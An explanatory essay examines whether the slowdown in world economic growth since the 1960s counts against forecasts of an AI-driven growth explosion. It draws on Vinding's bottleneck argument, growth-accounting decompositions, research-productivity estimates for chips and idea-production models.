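# Do falling economic growth rates count against an imminent AI growth explosion?

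## The argument that slowing growth tells against an AI growth explosion

A growth explosion is a rise in economic growth far beyond historical rates. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause one because they think machines able to do the work of scientists and engineers would speed up invention. Others doubt this, and one of their arguments is based on growth since the 1960s. Computers and software have done more of the world's calculating, designing and record-keeping in each decade since then, but world economic growth has slowed from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to around 3 percent in the 2010s. If more machine intelligence makes growth explode, it seems odd that growth fell while machine intelligence increased so much.

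The writer Magnus Vinding has made this argument most explicitly, and he offers it as weak evidence. How weak it is depends on what the growth figures measure and what kind of explosion is meant.

### What the growth figures measure

Economists usually use "growth" to mean growth in real gross domestic product (real GDP), which is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. Statisticians make this adjustment by dividing spending by a price index called the deflator. If spending rises by 5 percent and the deflator by 2 percent, real GDP grows by about 2.9 percent. Errors in the deflator therefore distort measured growth. If half of that 2 percent price rise actually paid for better products, then prices rose by only 1 percent, output grew by about 4 percent, and the published figure is too low.

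Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If real GDP grows by 3 percent while people work 1.5 percent more hours, labour productivity grows by about 1.5 percent.

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into contributions, using this identity:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Suppose that in the same economy, a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. If the capital stock grows by 3 percent, capital contributes 1 percentage point of the 3 percent output growth. The extra hours contribute another point, and the remaining point is TFP growth. Because economists calculate TFP growth by subtraction, it includes improvements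 in technology and management as well as any errors in the other figures. Computers can add to output growth through capital, when a firm buys servers, or through TFP, when it finds a better use for the servers it already has.

### How fast is explosive?

People who argue about explosive growth often have very different speeds in mind. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as world output growing more than 30 percent a year, and gave this a more than 10 percent chance of happening before 2100. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Vinding's *The future of growth* (2017), projects a much faster phase that should begin within about seventy years, with wealth doubling every seven to sixteen days. He assumes that the next jump in growth will resemble the last few, such as the one that came with industrialization.

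| Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | The world economy in the 2010s |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold |
| 100 percent | 1 year | The pace at which Vinding states his own doubts |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months | Vinding's illustration of a more extreme explosion |
| About 2 billion percent | 15 days | Hanson's projection |

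An economy that doubles every two months doubles six times in a year and ends the year 64 times as large, which is growth of 6,300 percent. Vinding puts the chance that self-improving AI will produce an economy that doubles in under a year at less than 20 percent. Someone could accept both this estimate and Davidson's, because they are estimates of different events.

None of these figures measures machine intelligence itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also criticizes growth assumptions he considers poorly supported, but he is arguing against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That could in principle happen while GDP grew at an ordinary pace if factors other than intelligence were limiting output, and Vinding thinks many are.

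### One bottleneck or many

Vinding first distinguishes two meanings of "intelligence". It can mean an individual's cognitive abilities, roughly what IQ tests aim to measure, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving goals such as putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the moon takes more than cognition. His fullest statement of the argument, a 2022 essay, contrasts two models of progress that differ in how large the gap is between these two abilities.

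In Vinding's Model 1, which could be called the single-bottleneck model, human cognitive abilities are by far the main driver of economic and technological progress and by far the main constraint on it. Once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks, that constraint disappears, AI systems improve themselves, and the economy doubles in months or weeks. Vinding attributes similar views to the mathematician I. J. Good, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others.

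In Model 2, the many-bottlenecks model, human cognition is one important limit among several, alongside scientific instruments, machine tools, power plants and chip factories. Each generation of tools determines what people can build next. Machines overtake people task by task over many decades, perhaps centuries, and growth roughly follows its existing trend. Vinding expects growth to stay near that trend even when machines surpass 80, 90 or 100 percent of human cognitive abilities, because manufacturing and energy will still limit it.

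On this second picture, self-improvement is already familiar. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding takes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers design new microprocessors on computers that run on Intel's existing ones. Faster chips allow better simulations, which help the engineers design faster chips. Naam points out that this loop has not caused runaway growth. Intel's percentage growth slowed as the company got larger. In a reply to the researcher Lukas Gloor, Vinding imagines everybody waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster and power stations would deliver no more energy. People could improve these things more quickly than before, but they would have to start with the equipment they already had.

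The two models are ends of a spectrum, and they do not cover every view. Hanson expects AI progress to spread across a whole economy of systems and industries, much as in the many-bottlenecks model, but he still expects explosive growth. Refuting the single-bottleneck model therefore does not rule out an explosion. Vinding accepts this, and claims only that an explosion is much less likely if many obstacles stand in its way rather than one, because removing any one of them would not be enough.

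### The argument in steps

Vinding did not arrive at the argument all at once. The reply to Gloor already contained its core in a sentence: computer-powered cognitive abilities had grown exponentially for decades while economic growth had modestly declined. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, a post from 2021, then collected a range of discouraging trends. Most economists forecast slower growth, innovation seemed to be slowing, Moore's law (the regular doubling of what chips can do) was nearing its end, and the fastest supercomputers had fallen behind their earlier trend. But the post left out the step from more machine cognition to less growth. The essay of 2022 puts the trends and that step together, and the reasoning runs like this:

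1. If human cognitive abilities were by far the main bottleneck on growth, growth rates should rise as machines surpass those abilities at more tasks and take a larger part in developing technology.
2. Machines have been doing both for decades.
3. Over those decades, growth rates have fallen.
4. So human cognition is probably not the overriding bottleneck, and advances in machine cognition appear to bring diminishing returns in growth: each further advance adds less to the growth rate than the one before.

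Vinding supports the claim about machines by pointing out that computers surpassed people at arithmetic and memory long ago, that their lead keeps growing, and that physicists and mathematicians now use supercomputers at the frontier of their fields. His evidence for the fall in growth is mainly world GDP, supported by total factor productivity (TFP) and several measures of computer hardware.

The conclusion contains two claims, and the second needs an extra assumption. Falling growth counts against the view that human cognition is the only thing holding the economy back and that machines have been steadily relieving that constraint. To infer diminishing returns as well, we must assume that nothing else pulled growth down over the same period. Vinding is suitably careful, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" diminishing returns. He considers each of his declining trends weak evidence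 against an explosion on its own, but thinks that together they give considerable reason for scepticism.

The weak reasons provide less evidence "in combination" than their number suggests, because they overlap. Vinding himself grants that growth in the economy, technology and science are closely connected, and that their declines are not wholly independent evidence. For example, slower progress in chips would itself slow GDP growth, so counting the two slowdowns separately partly counts the same thing twice.

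Vinding also points to physical limits. Electric motors and pumps already turn around 90 percent of their energy into useful work, so they cannot become ten times as efficient. In their history of the debate, *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's usual reply to such points. He accepts that each technology levels off, but says that a new one builds on it and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over AI's future are largely disagreements about the history of technological change, and that technical facts play a smaller part than the experts suppose. The growth record helps a little with this disagreement. The efficiency of existing motors doesn't show what machines nobody has invented yet could do. But world GDP includes the output of new technologies as well as old ones, and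 its growth rate has still fallen, which is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's view than the efficiency of any one device.

The record also counts against some formal projections. David Roodman's model of long-run growth predicted much higher growth in future, but Vinding notes that growth rates between 1980 and 2019 were all low in the range the model allowed, whereas nearly all those between 1600 and 1970 were high in it. Anyone who expects an explosion because growth sped up through most of history has to explain why it stopped speeding up.

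### Falling rates and rising amounts

An economy can add more each year even as its growth rate falls. An economy of size 100 that grows by 5 percent adds 5 in a year. If it doubles three times, to 800, and its growth rate drops to 3 percent, it adds 24 a year, nearly five times as much.

Vinding draws this distinction himself. His claim about diminishing returns concerns the effect of machines on the growth rate, and he can accept that machines may well be contributing more goods and services each year than ever before. Slow percentage growth could still make the world very rich. In his extreme example, if the world economy kept growing at 3 percent for 200 years, it would by then be adding more than eleven times today's output every year. He does not expect this, since he thinks the rate will keep falling.

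The growth rate is still the right measure when asking about an explosion. An economy can add a little more output each year than it did the year before, indefinitely, without ever approaching 30 percent annual growth, which would require the rate itself to rise about tenfold.

### Gradual and threshold versions

Whether slowing growth counts against an AI growth explosion depends on when the explosion is supposed to start. On the gradual version of the hypothesis, growth rises steadily as machines surpass people at more tasks, until it explodes. Vinding has this version in mind when he writes that the most straightforward form of Model 1 predicts rising growth now, and the slowdown is evidence against it. On the threshold version, growth stays ordinary until machines can do nearly all the tasks that matter, and only then explodes. Until then, the tasks left to people are weak links, which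 limit total output however fast everything else improves. Someone who holds this version would not have expected an explosion in 1990 or 2015, so the lack of one is very little evidence against it.

Vinding is aware of this reply and answers a similar one, in which growth explodes once machines master the right skills, such as strategic planning or writing code. He mainly objects that such skills would do little to improve hardware. Chip production depends on the sophistication of existing equipment as well as on information, and parts of it are close to physical limits. He likewise argues that if a million times as many agents were working on better software, a shortage of chips and energy would soon hold them back.

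Vinding also asks why machine planning or coding should set off a growth explosion when superhuman calculation never did. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects one skill to set off an explosion by itself. It has less force against the full threshold version. Calculators left people in charge of everything else, and it takes around twenty years to raise and train another person. A machine that could do the entire job would need no such person, and factories could make copies of it. Vinding answers that machines have been replacing people at one growth-relevant task after another for decades while growth slowed, so he sees no reason for the remaining replacements to come suddenly or to have a different effect. The disagreement is about whether automating the last tasks would affect growth differently from automating the earlier ones. The growth record cannot settle that, because people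 were still doing some of the work in every year it covers. Against the threshold version, then, Vinding's case has to rest mostly on his claims about hardware and energy.

### Where the argument can fail

Even against the gradual version, the argument works only if the slowdown is related to machines. Growth is the sum of contributions from different sources. Suppose computers once added 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth and now add 0.6, while slower growth in the number of workers has subtracted 1 point. Total growth has fallen by 0.6 points, although the computers' contribution has tripled. If the actual decline has causes like slower workforce growth, it isn't evidence of diminishing returns to machine cognition.

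The statistics may also miss the gains. GDP counts goods at their market prices, so a free online map adds little to it however many people use it, and a deflator that overlooks quality improvements makes them look like inflation. But unmeasured gains alone would not save the gradual version, because statisticians missed gains in the 1960s too. For true growth to be rising, the unmeasured part would have to have grown enough since then to more than make up a gap of about 2 percentage points a year.

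Alternatively, past growth may not predict growth in the last stage of automation. If the slowest tasks limit output, and people still perform those tasks, then sixty years of falling growth rates are poor evidence about an economy in which machines perform those tasks too.

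## World growth since 1960 and the causes of its decline

World output grew by about 5.1 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3.0 percent in the 2010s. The decade averages look more like a single drop that was nearly over by the 1980s, before most offices had a computer, than the steady decline Vinding describes. That timing matters for his argument, and so do the causes, because several that economists propose have nothing to do with machines.

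### One large drop, then a plateau

Vinding drew a straight line and a ten-year moving average through the World Bank's yearly world growth rates for 1961 to 2021. He admits that the straight line fits badly and offers it only as a guide to the overall direction. The yearly figures vary widely. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* lists a high of 6.6 percent in 1964 and a low of minus 2.8 percent in 2020. Even in the 1960s, when growth was generally fast, it was only 3.7 percent in 1967.

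Annual growth figures are so noisy that the choice of years changes the average. Vinding's 3 percent for the 2010s includes the rebound of 2010 and leaves out the pandemic recession of 2020. Growth from 2011 to 2020 averaged about 2.4 percent. Vinding told a reader that he had estimated the underlying rate for 2021 by averaging 2015 to 2022, which gave 2.65 percent. Averaging only 2020 to 2022 would have given 2.01 percent, which he thought too low because of the pandemic.

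World output equals the number of people multiplied by output per person, so its growth has two parts:

1 + growth of output = (1 + growth of population) × (1 + growth of output per person)

For the 1960s this gives 1.0197 × 1.0307 = 1.051, or growth of 5.1 percent. The table shows the same calculation for each later period, using the World Bank series *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*.

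| Period | Population, % a year | Output per person, % a year | World output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1970–80 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2000–10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 2010–19 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2019–24 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell by 0.80 percentage points, from 1.97 to 1.17 percent. Growth of output per person fell by 1.22 points, from 3.07 to 1.85 percent. Slower population growth therefore accounts for about two fifths of the decline in total output growth. Vinding accepts that population played a part, but says innovation per person has also declined.

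The later rows fit his explanation less well. From the 1980s to the 2010s, population growth fell by another 0.6 percentage points, but growth of output per person rose by almost as much, so total growth barely changed. World output per person grew most slowly in the 1980s, when personal computers were only starting to spread, and somewhat faster afterwards. Growth per person has therefore not declined steadily, though the later increase was nowhere near an explosion.

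Vinding also measures growth over doublings of the world economy instead of years. The economy has doubled about three times since 1960, and its growth rate has fallen. In the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, which reach back into prehistory, every earlier run of three doublings ended with faster growth than it began with. The economy doubled roughly three times between 600 BC and 1715, for example, and growth was much faster at the end than at the start. Vinding takes the reversal since 1960 as weak evidence that the long era of acceleration is over. It does count against simply extrapolating that acceleration, but it is a single reversal. Part of it also reflects slower population growth, which many growth theorists expect to slow the supply of new ideas too.

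The most recent forecasts are close to the plateau. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects world growth of 3.1 percent in 2026, after 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF says heavy investment in AI infrastructure is offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East.

These figures are not directly comparable with the table, because the IMF's headline figure weights countries by what their incomes can buy at home. This gives poorer, faster-growing countries a larger share than they have in the World Bank's dollar figures. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* gives forecasts of 2.1 percent for advanced economies and 3.7 percent for emerging and developing ones, which average to 3.1 percent only if advanced economies have a weight of about three eighths. With a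 weight of 60 percent, roughly their share of world output in dollars, the average would be about 2.7 percent. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table of growth at market exchange rates.

### Rich countries slowed while others caught up

Countries at the technological frontier already use the best available methods, so they can sustain growth in output per person only by finding better ones, while countries behind the frontier can grow by copying those countries' methods. A world average combines both kinds of growth, which makes it hard to see how much new technology contributes.

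The members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, are a rough stand-in for the frontier, though they include Mexico and Turkey, as well as South Korea, which did much of its catching up during these years. The next table compares the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for OECD Members* with its *Constant GDP per capita for Upper Middle Income Countries*, a group that includes China, and its *Constant GDP per capita for Lower Middle Income Countries*, which includes India.

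| Growth of output per person, % a year | OECD | Upper middle income | Lower middle income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 1970–80 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1980–90 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2000–10 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 2010–19 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 2019–24 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The OECD column is better evidence for Vinding's argument than the world series he used. Rich countries adopted computers first and most heavily, and their growth per person fell from 3.7 percent in the 1960s to 1.4 percent in the 2010s. The world figure rose after 1990 because other countries were catching up, and much of what they adopted, such as modern factories and power grids, had existed for decades.

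More than half of the decline in OECD growth came between the 1960s and the 1970s. The very low average for 2000 to 2010 is due in large part to the financial crisis. Output per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year until 2007, then fell by 4.5 percent in two years. But the recovery was also weak, and from 2007 to 2019 OECD output per person grew by only 0.9 percent a year. In Britain, total factor productivity (TFP) slowed too. According to the blog post *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution*, it grew by around 1 percent a year in the 2000s and 0.42 percent a year in the 2010s, then shrank slightly between 2019 and 2024.

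The two tables show that in the 2010s output per person grew by 1.4 percent in the OECD and by about 4 percent in both middle-income groups, but by only 1.8 percent in the world as a whole. The world figure is this low partly because rich countries produce most of the world's output in dollar terms. Population also grows faster in poorer countries, which pulls the world average down even if nobody becomes poorer. Suppose a billion people produce $40,000 each and another billion produce $2,000 each, an average of $21,000. If the poorer group grows to two billion and output per person in each group stays the same, the average falls to about $14,700.

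### Fewer new workers and smaller gains from schooling

The economist Dietrich Vollrath, in *Fully Grown* (2020), attempted a full decomposition for the United States. Output per person there grew by 2.25 percent a year from 1950 to 2000 and by 1.0 percent from 2000 to 2016. He divides the difference of 1.25 points like this:

- Slower growth of human capital, meaning the work, schooling and experience available per person: 0.80 points
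- The shift of spending from goods to services: 0.20 points
- Less turnover of workers and firms: 0.15 points
- Less movement of people between regions: 0.10 points

Almost two thirds of the slowdown Vollrath describes comes from changes in the number of workers per person and in their skills. Families had fewer children, the large post-war generation began to retire, and average schooling rose more slowly. He regards much of this as a sign of success, because people chose smaller families as they grew richer and as women gained more control over their lives.

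Crafts (2017), in *Whither Economic Growth?*, reports that American output per person typically grew faster than output per hour in the forty years before the financial crisis. Crafts expected it to grow more slowly than output per hour from then on, because the population was ageing and there was little room left to bring more people into work. Education also adds less to growth than it did, because a country can send a whole generation to secondary school for the first time only once.

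Workforce growth has slowed worldwide too. Knoema's *Five Decades of Global Growth Deceleration* cites United Nations figures in which the population aged 15 to 64 grew by 2.2 percent in 1970 and by less than 1 percent in 2020. If two thirds of income goes to labour, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in workforce growth takes about 0.8 points off output growth. This is mostly the same as the population effect in the first table, so adding the two together would involve double counting.

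This isn't evidence about the returns to software, because smaller families and retirements would have slowed growth with or without computers. It does show that machines haven't yet replaced enough of the missing workers to keep growth up, but people who hold the threshold version would expect that.

### Services, reconstruction and investment

The shift to services slows overall growth even if productivity keeps growing at the same rate in each industry. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in making goods and by 1 percent in services such as teaching and nursing. If people divide their spending equally between the two, overall productivity grows by 2 percent. If goods shrink to a quarter of spending, it grows by 1.5 percent. The share spent on goods falls partly because machines have made them cheaper.

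Vollrath's estimate of this effect is modest, at 0.20 points, but the effect bears on Vinding's argument more directly than ageing does, because successfully automating one part of the economy makes the rest matter more, as the many-bottlenecks model predicts. The drag would shrink or disappear if machines could teach and nurse, since slow-growing services would then become fast-growing ones.

The end of post-war reconstruction matters mainly because it makes the 1960s a misleading starting point. Crafts says that Western Europe grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s by rebuilding after the war, moving workers from farms to factories, opening its economies to each other and copying American methods. These sources of growth had disappeared or greatly weakened by the late twentieth century. Crafts does not estimate how much each contributed, but their decline could explain a good part of the 1.4-point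 fall in OECD growth between the 1960s and the 1970s. The oil shocks of the 1970s are an obvious rival explanation. From the 1970s to the 2010s, OECD growth fell by only 0.9 points.

Weak investment is a common explanation for slower growth after 2008. Businesses that had lost money or credit in the financial crisis bought less equipment, so their workers had less to work with. In Knoema's longer comparison, investment fell from 25.5 percent of world output in 1970 to 23.8 percent in 2019. As a rough estimate, if the capital stock is worth three years of output, that 1.7-point drop lowers capital growth by almost 0.6 points at first. With a third of income going to capital, output growth falls by about 0.2 points.

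It is less clear that a banking crisis has to depress productivity for a decade. Crafts points out that American TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, through the worst banking crisis in the country's history, because invention was so strong. Slower growth may also reduce investment. Firms invest less if they see few profitable uses for new equipment, including software, so weak investment could be partly a symptom of the diminishing returns Vinding has in mind. The investment figures alone can't show whether investment or growth weakened first.

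### Have the big inventions run out?

Some economists think that technological progress itself has slowed. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 changed almost every part of life and could only be made once. Electric light replaced the oil lamp, running water meant people no longer had to carry buckets, and the telephone let people talk over long distances. Computers transformed a narrower range of activities. Gordon finds that American TFP grew about a third as fast after 1970 as it had between 1920 and 1970.

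Tyler Cowen makes a related case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argues that the United States had picked its "low-hanging fruit", by which he means free land, the major technologies developed since the late nineteenth century, and many bright children who had never been to school. Only the second concerns invention, so even if Cowen is right, part of the stagnation he describes has nothing to do with what machines can do.

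Crafts takes a middle position. He thinks information technology contributed a great deal in a short time, but less than electricity, the combustion engine and other earlier advances combined. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a period of slow growth. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen told the American Economic Association that technological progress was too weak to prevent lasting high unemployment, although TFP was growing very fast at the time and the post-war boom was not far off. In 2017 Crafts thought that AI and robots might bring American labour productivity growth back above 2 percent a year, which would be a recovery but far short of a growth explosion.

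Of the proposed causes, this one best supports Vinding's argument. Researchers had far better computers in 2010 than in 1960. If useful inventions still became harder to find, then a lack of computing power wasn't the main thing holding invention back, at least while people did the rest of the research. This is weaker evidence about machines that could do the research themselves. The argument also depends heavily on the judgement that technological progress really slowed, which is hard to separate from the other factors in TFP.

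In *Why Is Productivity Slowing Down?* (2024), the economists Ian Goldin, Pantelis Koutroumpis, François Lafond and Julian Winkler assessed the competing explanations. They compared the years after 2005 with the decade before in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where growth in output per hour had fallen by between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points. No single cause explained the fall, but several together accounted for much of it, including slower growth of capital per worker, the slowdown in world trade and errors in measurement. Workers and capital also moved to more productive firms less effectively than before.

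Goldin and his colleagues also measure the contribution of weaker spillovers from intangible capital, which is closer to Vinding's subject. Spillovers are benefits that one firm's software, designs or research bring to other firms. If a company keeps its best software to itself, for instance, its rivals gain little from it. That would count as diminishing returns for the economy as a whole even if the software improved every year, but the obstacle would be how knowledge spreads, not how capable the machines are. Goldin and his colleagues also discuss evidence on whether innovation itself has slowed, but they do not put a number on it.

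They and Vollrath seem to disagree about demography mostly because they measure different things. Vollrath explains output per person, which falls when a smaller share of people work. Output per hour excludes that effect, because a retiree contributes neither output nor hours.

### The missing counterfactual

All of these studies compare one period with another. To learn how software affected growth, we would need to compare the actual economy with one that had the same ageing population, services and financial crisis, but whose computers had not improved. Growth there might have fallen much further. No such economy exists, because every rich country adopted computers over roughly the same decades.

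The United States and Europe offer the nearest thing to a comparison. Computers were on sale in both, but from the mid-1990s until the financial crisis productivity grew more slowly in Europe. Crafts discusses a common explanation, that firms had to reorganise to benefit from the new technology and that European rules on hiring and competition made this harder. On this account, the rules held back productivity more than before, even though they hadn't become stricter. If so, software did raise American growth above what it would otherwise have been, but its effect also depended on other conditions, such as regulation. This is suggestive at best, since the two economies differed in many other ways.

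Even a complete explanation of the slowdown doesn't settle the argument without the counterfactual. If Vollrath is right that demography, services and reduced mobility explain the whole 1.25-point decline in the United States, then technology explains none of it, and the slowdown is no evidence that software's contribution has shrunk. But that result would still count against the gradual version. Computers improved enormously between 1950 and 2016, so on that version technology should have added more to growth in the later period, not the same amount.

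That reply works only if other technologies' contribution to growth held steady, and Gordon's account suggests that it didn't. For example, technology might have added 1 percentage point a year to growth in both periods. In the first, older inventions such as electricity contributed 0.9 points and software 0.1. In the second, each contributed 0.5. Total growth from technology would look flat even though software's contribution had increased fivefold. So Gordon's thesis, which Vinding cites as support for slower growth ahead, also makes it more plausible that the returns to software were rising all along.

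## Chip research, population and the feedback from output to ideas

Growth figures mix the effects of technology with those of ageing, schooling and much else. Research budgets allow a more direct test of whether ideas have become harder to find, because economists can compare the effort that went into a technology with the progress that came out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made this comparison for a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the product of two numbers:

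growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the research effort. If ten times as many researchers produce the same growth as before, research productivity has fallen by 90%.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Computer chips make a good test because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Since progress was so steady, changes in research effort are easy to interpret. Bloom and his colleagues divided firms' spending on semiconductor research by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives an approximate number of researchers and keeps rising salaries from looking like rising effort. They found that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means effort grew by about 7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014.

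Research spending has to be adjusted for wages, but progress can be measured by counting transistors, which requires no deflator. The result also supports Vinding's argument better than the GDP figures do. The engineers of 2014 had vastly better computers than those of 1971, yet they needed many more colleagues to keep up the same pace. The figures show that better computers didn't help enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work, though they may have helped somewhat, since the engineers might have needed even more colleagues without them.

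A cruder estimate in a Soft Machines blog post, *Eroom's law strikes again*, is that the research spending needed to double computing power rose by about 18 percent a year. At that rate it doubles roughly every four years, compared with every ten in Bloom's figures. The two aren't quite comparable, because the post uses processing power rather than transistor counts, and a small part of its increase reflects higher pay for researchers, which Bloom and his colleagues remove.

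Bloom and his colleagues find that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. The country would have needed about 25 times as much research in 2020 as in 1960 to keep growth constant. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, uses this result to argue against forecasts of explosive growth.

The economy-wide result is less secure than the one for chips because it relies on total factor productivity (TFP), which reflects much besides technology, and because it measures progress in percentages. FAI cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that American TFP has risen by fairly constant amounts each year, with one break around 1930. If technology normally advances this way, its percentage growth falls automatically as its level rises. But constant gains from a much larger research effort still mean that returns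 to research are diminishing.

### How growth can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Growth theorists describe research with an idea production function, which relates new ideas to the number of researchers and to existing knowledge. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard form that goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

new technology per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

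Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of new technology they produce if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same amount each year, so the percentage rate halves every time technology doubles. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

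growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

If λ and β are both 1 and technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, its later growth depends on research effort.

| Level of technology | Growth if effort stays the same | Growth if effort doubles with each doubling of technology | Growth if effort quadruples with each doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
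| 4 | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| 8 | 0.25% | 2% | 16% |

Research productivity halves at every step in all three columns, yet growth fades in one, holds steady in another and accelerates in the last. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion. With a fixed research effort, growth would accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that estimates of β for industries from agriculture to semiconductors are well above zero.

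The ratio λ/β, often called the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once. For the US economy, Bloom's estimate is 0.32, so research effort growing by 5 percent a year sustains TFP growth of about 1.6 percent. If effort grew by only 1 percent a year, roughly as fast as world population, TFP growth would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent.

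The return is far higher for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a return of around five doublings per doubling of effort. Chips are the standard example of diminishing returns, yet extra research on them produced unusually large gains. Research productivity fell a long way largely because the technology advanced so far.

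### More food, more people, more ideas

For most of history, research effort grew because population grew. Better tools and crops fed more people, some of whom had further ideas. Suppose that twice as many farmers on the same land can harvest 68 percent more. Sixteen times as many farmers would then harvest only eight times as much. If technology also doubles, they would harvest 16 times as much, so the land could support 16 times as many people at the old standard of living. If the number of inventive people rises 16-fold with each doubling of technology, growth accelerates even if ideas become much harder to find.

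David Roodman's model expresses this loop in a single equation, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks. He fitted it to estimates of world output going back 12,000 years. Models of this type reach infinite output on a definite date. For example, suppose the growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of output. An economy that starts growing at 5 percent a year takes about 12 years to double, about 8 to double again and about 6 to double a third time, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Real output can't become infinite, so such a result only means that growth becomes extremely fast before something outside the model stops it.

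The model has fitted the data badly since about 1970. In the square-root example, the three doublings since 1960 would have raised world growth from 5 percent to about 14 percent, but it fell to about 3 percent. Roodman acknowledges that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicted from earlier history. Vinding adds that the poor fit is hard to see on a chart with calendar years on its axis, because the last few decades take up very little of the 12,000 years shown but contain three of the economy's doublings.

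He would start the comparison even earlier. World output was about $5.4 trillion in 1955, at 1990 prices, and four doublings bring that to $87 trillion, close to world output when he was writing. Growth fell by nearly half over those four doublings. He thinks a curve that rises to a peak around 1960 and falls symmetrically afterwards would fit better than Roodman's. His theoretical reason is that the supply of growth-raising innovations is finite, so growth has to peak. That seems right, but it doesn't show that growth has already peaked, and post-war reconstruction inflated growth in the 1960s.

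### Did falling birth rates break the loop?

A reader who discussed the essay with Vinding offered a different explanation for the slowdown. In the demographic transition, people have fewer children as they get richer. Extra output then stops producing extra people, which breaks the feedback loop that had accelerated growth. On this account, the decline over three doublings is unprecedented because nothing had broken the loop before. The reader thought AI could restore it, since society could build AI researchers instead of relying on births for more human ones.

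In reply, Vinding cited the decline in innovations per person, which is roughly fivefold on one of his charts. The reader pointed out that the list of discoveries came from a 1993 book by Isaac Asimov, which may leave out recent work whose importance nobody had yet recognised, and that the decline on the charts begins around 1900, long before growth slowed. Vinding granted the first point. On the second, he said that a long decline could still have contributed to the slowdown after 1960.

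I think it matters more that loop models already allow for fewer innovations per person. A writer who has posted a series on AI and growth made this point to Vinding in another exchange, while agreeing that the deceleration was an important reason for caution. In the last column of the table above, growth still explodes even though every researcher achieves less than before.

The demographic explanation is also incomplete. The loop from output to people had weakened, but research effort kept growing after 1960, and much faster than population, because rich countries moved a rising share of their people into research. Growth still did not accelerate. The idea production function predicts this with a return of 0.32, because effort that doubles every 13 years is then only just enough to keep growth constant.

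Vinding also doubts that machines would multiply fast enough to restart the loop. The number of industrial robots grows by about 12 percent a year. He argues that if robots became the relevant population and innovation per head kept declining, total growth would not exceed 12 percent. That limit holds only if output per robot stops rising. With fewer inventions per robot, output per robot would still rise, but more slowly, so total growth would be somewhat above 12 percent, which is still far from explosive.

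The reader objected to the 12 percent figure itself, arguing that sales of a technology while it is worse than its rival are a poor guide to how fast it will spread once it is better, just as sales of early personal computers were a poor guide to the 1980s. Vinding again answered that machines overtake people gradually, one task at a time.

### Did growth give warning of the Industrial Revolution?

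Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of jumps between three growth modes, each with a fairly steady rate. In his account, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. The growth rate in one mode gave little indication of when the next would begin.

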